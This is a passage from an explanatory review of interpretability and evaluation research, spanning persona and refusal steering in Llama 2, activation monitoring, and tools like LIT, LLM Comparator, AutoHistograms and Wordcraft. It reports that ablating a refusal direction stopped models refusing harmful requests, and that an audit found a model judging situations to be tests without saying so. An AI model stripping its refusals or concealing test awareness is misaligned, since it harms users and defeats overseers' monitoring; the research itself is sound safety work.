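The way the team built the vectors may explain part of this. Every vector is a "yes" minus a "no", and the paper notes that vectors for "yes" resemble each other whatever the question. Even the refusal and fulfilment vectors, which should be opposites, have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 at its lowest. Suppose the refusal vector is y + r and the fulfilment vector is y − r, where y is the shared "yes" part, r is the part about refusing, and the two are perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is then

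(‖y‖² − ‖r‖²) / (‖y‖² + ‖r‖²)

which equals 0.4 when y makes up 70% of the squared length. On this simple model, most of the refusal vector has nothing to do with refusing. A high similarity to it is then weaker evidence than it looks, and subtracting it is a poor test of how far one can steer refusal directly.

Arditi and colleagues found a much stronger refusal direction by comparing hidden representations of harmful and harmless requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they report that removing this direction largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The claim that changing the persona works better than changing refusal therefore probably holds only for the refusal vector used in the persona paper.

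### Ratings and the second model

All of the response rates depend on what the raters counted as harmful, and the human raters disagreed about that. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.415. Krippendorff advises against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.67.

Adding the automatic rater to the pool lowered alpha only slightly, to 0.378, and the team took this to mean that the rater is a reasonable proxy. The drop understates the rater's disagreement with people, because the pool still includes comparisons between people. If three people and the automatic rater graded each answer, half of the comparisons were between people, and agreement between the rater and a person was probably nearer 0.34. The human ratings also seem to come from the early-decoding experiment, not the steered answers.

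An answer that starts to cooperate counts as a response even if nothing in it would help anyone do harm. The response rate therefore measures how often the model starts to cooperate, and it could be much higher than the rate of answers that would help someone do harm.

Persona steering has been tested on only one other model, Google's Gemma 7B, and that test was preliminary. Success at any layer again counted. The selfish vector, the most effective one on Llama 2, made almost no difference: the response rate was 59% with it added and 61% with it subtracted. The coffee drinker's vector, which should have no effect, gave 78% when added and 58% when subtracted. Adding a vector rather than subtracting it raised the rate by 18 points for a user who likes AI and by 17 for a user who opposes AI. Some personas, such as "close-minded" and "altruistic", did behave as expected. But because opposite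 personas and a taste for coffee had similar effects, the shared "yes" part of the vectors is a likelier cause than the model's picture of its user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expect their findings to generalise beyond Llama 2 but say that this needs further work.

### Whether the user should matter

*Who's asking?* calls the influence of personas problematic to the extent that a model's decision should be independent of the user's attributes. The abstract on Google's research site more bluntly describes the model as "deeply biased with respect to user persona".

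There is a good case for a model withholding the same information from every user. Instructions for fraud do the same damage whoever receives them. Anyone can claim to be trustworthy, and a model that infers character from a few sentences will often be wrong. A model whose picture of the user includes gender or politics may also discriminate.

The case for considering the user is that the same information can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A doctor who asks about the maximum dose of a drug needs an answer, and refusing everyone can also do harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes roughly this view. It allows more latitude when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but warns that people may pose as professionals to get around safeguards.

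These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different kinds of evidence. A hospital can verify that someone is a doctor, and the profession is relevant to the question. The persona study manipulated attributes like unselfishness, and an impression that the user is unselfish is neither verified nor very relevant. Its results are a reason to distrust inferences about a user's character, but they have little bearing on verified identity.

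OpenAI's 2025 safe-completions approach depends less on reading the user correctly. It trains a model to give the most helpful answer a safety policy allows, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal based on the user's apparent intent. A model trained this way might answer a risky question with general safety information. The persona study's automatic rater could count that as a response, so a newer model might behave well but score badly on the study's measure.

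Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking? Evaluating LLM Robustness to Inquiry Personas in Factual Question Answering*, accept that a model may adjust its wording to the person asking a factual question, but hold that the facts should stay the same. They put self-descriptions in front of questions from five datasets and tested six models, including versions of Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The descriptions varied in traits such as expertise, reading level and credulity, and the team reports that such details can make answers less reliable. The team changed only the text of the prompts and did not need access to the models' internals.

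### Reading the model's picture of the user

A developer can also measure a persona direction without changing it. Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) did this for the model's own character, using directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers used these directions to detect shifts in a model's behaviour and to flag training data likely to cause them. A similar monitor for the user persona could record how selfish or unlawful the model represents the user as being, and developers could then check whether refusals depend on that representation when they shouldn't.

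Researchers have also developed newer methods than Patchscopes for putting hidden representations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a language model's hidden representations and another to reconstruct them from the descriptions alone. Descriptions that leave out too much make the reconstruction worse, so training favors informative descriptions, although it doesn't directly reward faithful ones. The descriptions revealed traits of the user that the language model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases where the model took a situation to be a test without saying so.

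In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Anthropic had moved its interpretability research towards uses like this. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate hidden representations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

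## Interactive tools for inspecting models, exploring text and writing

Developers can learn much about a model by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes, without decoding the model's hidden representations. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) combines this kind of test with explanations of single predictions and statistics for whole datasets. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) built LIT, which they describe in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, because switching between separate tools could take days of work.

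### From one prediction to a pattern

The user writes a short script that loads a model and a dataset, and LIT opens in a web browser. One panel lists the data, and another plots it as a cloud of points, much like the Embedding Projector. Others show accuracy, attention weights and salience maps, which shade each word by its estimated importance to a prediction. The panels are linked, so selecting a cluster also shows the model's accuracy on it.

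In one example, the researchers tested whether a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative could handle negation. They searched for "not" and found 56 reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly. For "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the salience map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". When the researchers removed "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive, so the model had not simply learned to treat "not" as negative.

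A second example concerns gender bias in coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence in the Winogender test set mentions a worker (such as a technician), another person (such as a customer) and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Tenney and colleagues first compared two sentences side by side to see how the pronoun affected the prediction. They then used a plot to select the occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women, and split the results by pronoun and by correct answer.

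When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones, which is worse than choosing between the two people at random. The gap fits a stereotype about jobs, but a model that handled female pronouns badly everywhere would show the same gap, so a user would also need to check whether the gap reverses for occupations with mostly female workers.

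LIT can also search the training data. In one example, a summarising model wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". The 25 most similar training passages contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times, so the model may have learned the phrase from them. Confirming this would require retraining the model without such passages.

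In 2020 the interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once. It was not designed for monitoring a model during training, and methods that manipulate a model's internals needed extra code.

### Comparing two models' answers

Unlike a coreference question, a request for a polite email has many acceptable answers, so developers often ask a third model to judge which of two answers is better. In *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) found that Google teams could get an overall score this way but struggled to learn what explained it.

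Their tool takes a set of prompts, two models' answers to each, and the judge's ratings and reasons. Ratings run from 1.5 (answer A is much better) to −1.5 (answer B is much better). Developers usually have the judge rate each pair several times and average the results. Under a typical rule, an average above 0.3 is a win for A, one below −0.3 is a win for B, and anything between is a tie. If four ratings are 1.0 (A is better) and two are −1.5, the average is (4 − 3)/6, or about 0.17, so the result is a tie even though two-thirds of the ratings favored A.

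LLM Comparator then breaks down the results in three ways:

- **When a model wins:** a chart of scores by type of prompt, such as coding or email.
- **Why it wins:** groups of similar reasons. One language model condenses the judge's reasons into bullet points and another proposes labels such as "is more concise". The tool assigns bullets to labels by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
- **How the answers differ:** phrases more common in one model's answers, and checks that users write themselves, such as a word count.

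Six Google employees used the tool in 45-minute sessions to analyse evaluations of their own models. One noticed that their model answered a coding question with only code while the baseline added an explanation, and suspected a pattern. The judge's reason "Provide clear explanations" favoured the baseline much more often, which supported this suspicion. Another participant started from a category with an unusually high win rate, saw that the judge's reasons mentioned conciseness, and used a word count to find very short, problematic answers.

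That second case shows why users have to check the judge. LLM Comparator organises the judge's ratings and reasons but has no independent measure of quality, and the reasons a judge gives may not be what determined its rating. One participant read examples to see whether the judge was working correctly, and another hid the scores and tried to predict them. The tool can also group reasons wrongly. Kahng and colleagues point out that embeddings reflect sentence structure as well as meaning, which is consistent with the BERT findings. Two reasons may therefore be grouped together because of their phrasing.

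The tool attracted over 400 users within three months, which is good evidence that developers wanted something better than a spreadsheet. It is weaker evidence that the tool improved their decisions.

### Charting what a dataset contains

AutoHistograms works on a single collection of text and needs no judge. Reif, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Histograms*, wanted to summarise features that are specific to a dataset, such as instruments in texts about music or symptoms in medical ones. The software

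1. extracts nouns and numbers and keeps the 2,000 most frequent
2. computes their embeddings and groups nearby ones, repeating this with different numbers of groups so that "email" can count as both communication and computing
3. keeps groups of three to 15 items and has a language model label them
4. shows how often each item occurs in a bar chart.

The tool might put "covid 19" and "the flu" in a chart of infectious diseases. A user can also ask for a new chart, such as one of body parts. A language model suggests examples, the tool finds items in the dataset with similar embeddings, and the user chooses which to include.

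The team tested the accuracy of AutoHistograms on three datasets with known topics. They compared it with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method that finds words that tend to occur together, and with fixed word lists for categories such as religions and professions.

| Measure (average, %) | AutoHistograms | LDA | Fixed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known topics matched | 86.7 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
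| Texts covered | 98.4 | 100 | 25.7 |
| Labels not shared with another dataset | 61.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Word groups labelled correctly | 69.5 | n/a | 100 |

The first row probably overstates the advantage over LDA, because the team left LDA at its default of ten topics, whereas AutoHistograms can produce many more charts, and each one is another chance to match. The 69.5% for labels may be too low. It comes from a separate test on groups of words from a lexical database. The test counted a label as correct only if it contained the database's own term, so a good synonym counted as an error.

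Ten Google practitioners then explored a dataset of chatbot answers to medical questions without being told what it was. All ten identified the subject, and nine looked at the charts before the texts. Six commented on the chart of diseases, where "cancer" appeared 144 times and the next most common item appeared 14 times. Four searched for "advice" or made a chart of related terms, which helped participants find answers such as "I'm not a doctor, but lemon and tea usually work for me."

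The tool is less suited to finding rare problems. Reif and colleagues wanted it to reveal small groups of texts, such as a few with fringe medical advice, but step 1 discards any term outside the most frequent 2,000. The tool also misses anything that depends on context, so a sexually explicit sentence with no explicit words would not stand out. The public code, PAIR-code's *Automatic histograms* (2023), last updated in June 2025, still requires access to PaLM, which is an obstacle for anyone who wants to try the tool now.

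### Whether inspection tools improve judgments

Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) found in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* that the ten practitioners they studied did not agree on what data quality is, which makes it difficult to test whether a tool helps people judge it.

None of the papers on LIT, LLM Comparator and AutoHistograms compares people who used the tool with people who used a spreadsheet. The LIT paper consists of demonstrations by the tool's developers. The other two studies show that people could find interesting things in short sessions, but not how many they missed or would have found without the tool. Three of the ten AutoHistograms participants had seen or used earlier versions.

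The 2026 study of GROVE did compare the graph with a plain list. The graph helped people judge variety but made them worse at answering questions about details. Other visual summaries may well involve the same trade-off, which is a reason to keep the original texts easy to access, as all three earlier tools do.

### Three operations in a story editor

*Wordcraft* (Coenen, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary text editor with a panel of commands beside it, which story writers use to get suggestions from a language model. The first version used Meena, a Google model trained for conversation. The editor turned the command and the story into a prompt, usually with a few worked examples in front. The researchers did not train Meena further for each command.

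The simplest command continues a story. When the researchers gave Meena only the sentence "An elderly man was sitting alone on a dark path", it generated a conversational reply saying it did not understand. When they labelled the sentence as the story so far and asked for the next sentence, the suggestions included "The air was cold but he was warm inside."

When the writer selects words to replace, the editor swaps them for a blank and prompts the model to fill it with a certain number of words. In one test the story read "Suddenly", then a blank, then "It was beautiful." Meena sometimes generated a question about what the story was about instead of filling the blank. With six examples in the prompt, it generated "an angel appeared, shining brightly", which fits the story but is five words long instead of the requested four.

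The third operation rewrites a passage. When asked to make the sentence about the elderly man more humorous, Meena wrote that he was walking home when a little fox "started laughing at his outfit". This changed the events as well as the tone, since the man had originally been sitting on the path. Coenen and colleagues also found that quality varied widely and that small changes to a prompt's wording could have large effects.

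### Rewriting in a style the model has not been shown

Developers can't prepare examples of every style a writer might request. *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (Reif, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by using one fixed set of varied examples for all requests. The prompt shows seven rewrites, including one that is scarier, one about clowns and one that includes the word "snow", then presents the new text and the new request in the same format. The researchers call this augmented zero-shot learning because the model gets examples of rewriting but none of the target style.

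One request was to make a sentence more melodramatic. The original sentence described an old man standing in the street "in a weatherbeaten brown coat". None of the seven examples in the prompt was melodramatic. The model, a version of Google's LaMDA, described a "grizzled old man, the light of life faded from his sunken eyes", which is melodramatic but omits the coat.

Six professional raters scored rewrites of 50 sentences in six styles. They gave the method's output almost the same marks for style, meaning and fluency as rewrites by the researchers. The standard for meaning was fairly lenient, since raters were told not to penalise changes that the style required. Asking for a rewrite without giving any examples did worst, and failed to produce a usable answer 25.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the new method. The researchers scored unusable answers as zero, so part of the improvement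 came from showing the model what format to use.

Melodrama is also one of the weaker cases for the method, because the model tended towards it without being asked. As a control, the researchers asked the model only to paraphrase, and raters often found those paraphrases more melodramatic and more formal too.

The method was less faithful to the original wording than systems trained for a particular style. It switched restaurant reviews between negative and positive with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for one well-known trained system, but it scored only 10.4 for overlap with human rewrites, compared with 55.1 for the trained system. In one review, "gotten worse and worse" should have become "gotten better and better", but the model wrote a new sentence about excellent service. It also invented details, which may be welcome in fiction but not in a summary.

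Today's chat models can usually rewrite a passage from a plain request, so the recipe matters mainly because it showed early on that varied examples could teach a model a general task. The recipe also let users define the task themselves. Thirty members of a creative writing group made 333 rewrite requests, including "to be about mining" and "to be less diabolical".

### Filling gaps and continuing with one model

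Filling gaps in text was harder for the models of the time than rewriting it. In *The Case for a Single Model that can Both Generate Continuations* (2022), Ippolito, Dugan and colleagues, including Reif, tested whether one model could both continue a text and fill a gap in it. They compared T5 (0.8 billion parameters), which learned in pretraining to restore missing stretches of text, with a version of LaMDA (137 billion parameters) that had learned only to continue text.

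The main automatic measure was perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. On Reddit stories with a gap to fill, T5's versions scored 14.08 and LaMDA's 19.48, while the original text scored 12.99. The scores were computed with LaMDA, which should if anything have favoured its own output. LaMDA did better than T5 on a set of very simple five-sentence stories.

Human raters judged 70 examples. When LaMDA filled a gap, they preferred the text it wrote using only what came before the gap to the text it wrote using both sides. For ordinary continuation, they rated LaMDA highest, but a T5 model with further training came close despite being about 170 times smaller. The further training also let users specify an approximate length or words to include.

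Ippolito and colleagues concluded that developers should start with a model that can fill gaps, because continuing a text is just filling a gap at the end. A month later, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, showed that a continuation model could learn the task if developers rearranged its training text. They cut a document into a beginning, middle and end, and moved the middle to the end. Take this short story:

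- **Original order:** The man sat down. / He saw a deer. / It was beautiful.
- **Training order:** The man sat down. / It was beautiful. / He saw a deer.

Special markers show where each piece belongs. The model still predicts one token at a time, but when it reaches "He saw a deer", the text on both sides is already in its input. To fill a gap later, the software supplies the beginning and end in this format, and the model writes the middle.

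The OpenAI team trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without this change. Rearranging half of the documents did not make the models worse at ordinary continuation. Adding the skill after pretraining was possible but took a lot of extra computation.

The 2022 result for LaMDA therefore reflects how developers had trained such models, not a limit of models that write from left to right. Bavarian and colleagues tested generated text for filling gaps mostly on computer code, where software can check whether the result works, so their findings are weaker evidence about the quality of a sentence generated for the middle of a story.

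### What writers made of Wordcraft

In March 2022, Yuan, Coenen and Reif reported on a study in which people wrote short stories with and without Wordcraft. They concluded that its suggestions could help writers who were stuck. Professionals were less satisfied with the tool in a later study, *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022). For that study, which did not involve Reif, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues paid 13 published writers to use Wordcraft, by then running on LaMDA, over eight weeks.

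The writers found Wordcraft most useful for brainstorming and inventing details. For one writer's story about godlike Worm-Mothers, it suggested that they swallow birds whole. But writers often had to read dozens of suggestions to find a good one, and nearly all noticed that Wordcraft's default voice was bland. The novelist Robin Sloan questioned the point of a tool that would "inject a few details I might have come up with on my own".

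The suggestions also tended towards familiar plots. When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas tried to write a lesbian romance, the tool kept proposing a male character or turning the relationship into a friendship. Another participant found that it tended to avoid making characters mean, which the researchers linked to LaMDA's training as a safe conversational partner.

Wordcraft tried to put a character named Sarah into every participant's story because several of the worked examples in the prompts behind its commands included that name. Examples that show a model how to do a task can evidently also pass their content into its output, and the writers could not see or edit the ones Wordcraft used.

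All the writers complained that the model understood their stories poorly. One reason was that this version of LaMDA could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, including the examples, so the software had to cut parts of longer stories. Current models can read whole books, which largely removes that cause. Bland writing has been a longer-lasting problem, judging by how many characters in the GROVE study were named Elara.

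Several writers gave up their original idea and wrote the story that Wordcraft's suggestions led towards. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a review of 109 papers with interviews of 15 writers, lists loss of agency and ownership among the concerns about such tools. But Aaron Winslow, one of the 13 Wordcraft writers, wrote that letting it guide him was more fun and led to more original stories than using it on ideas he already had.
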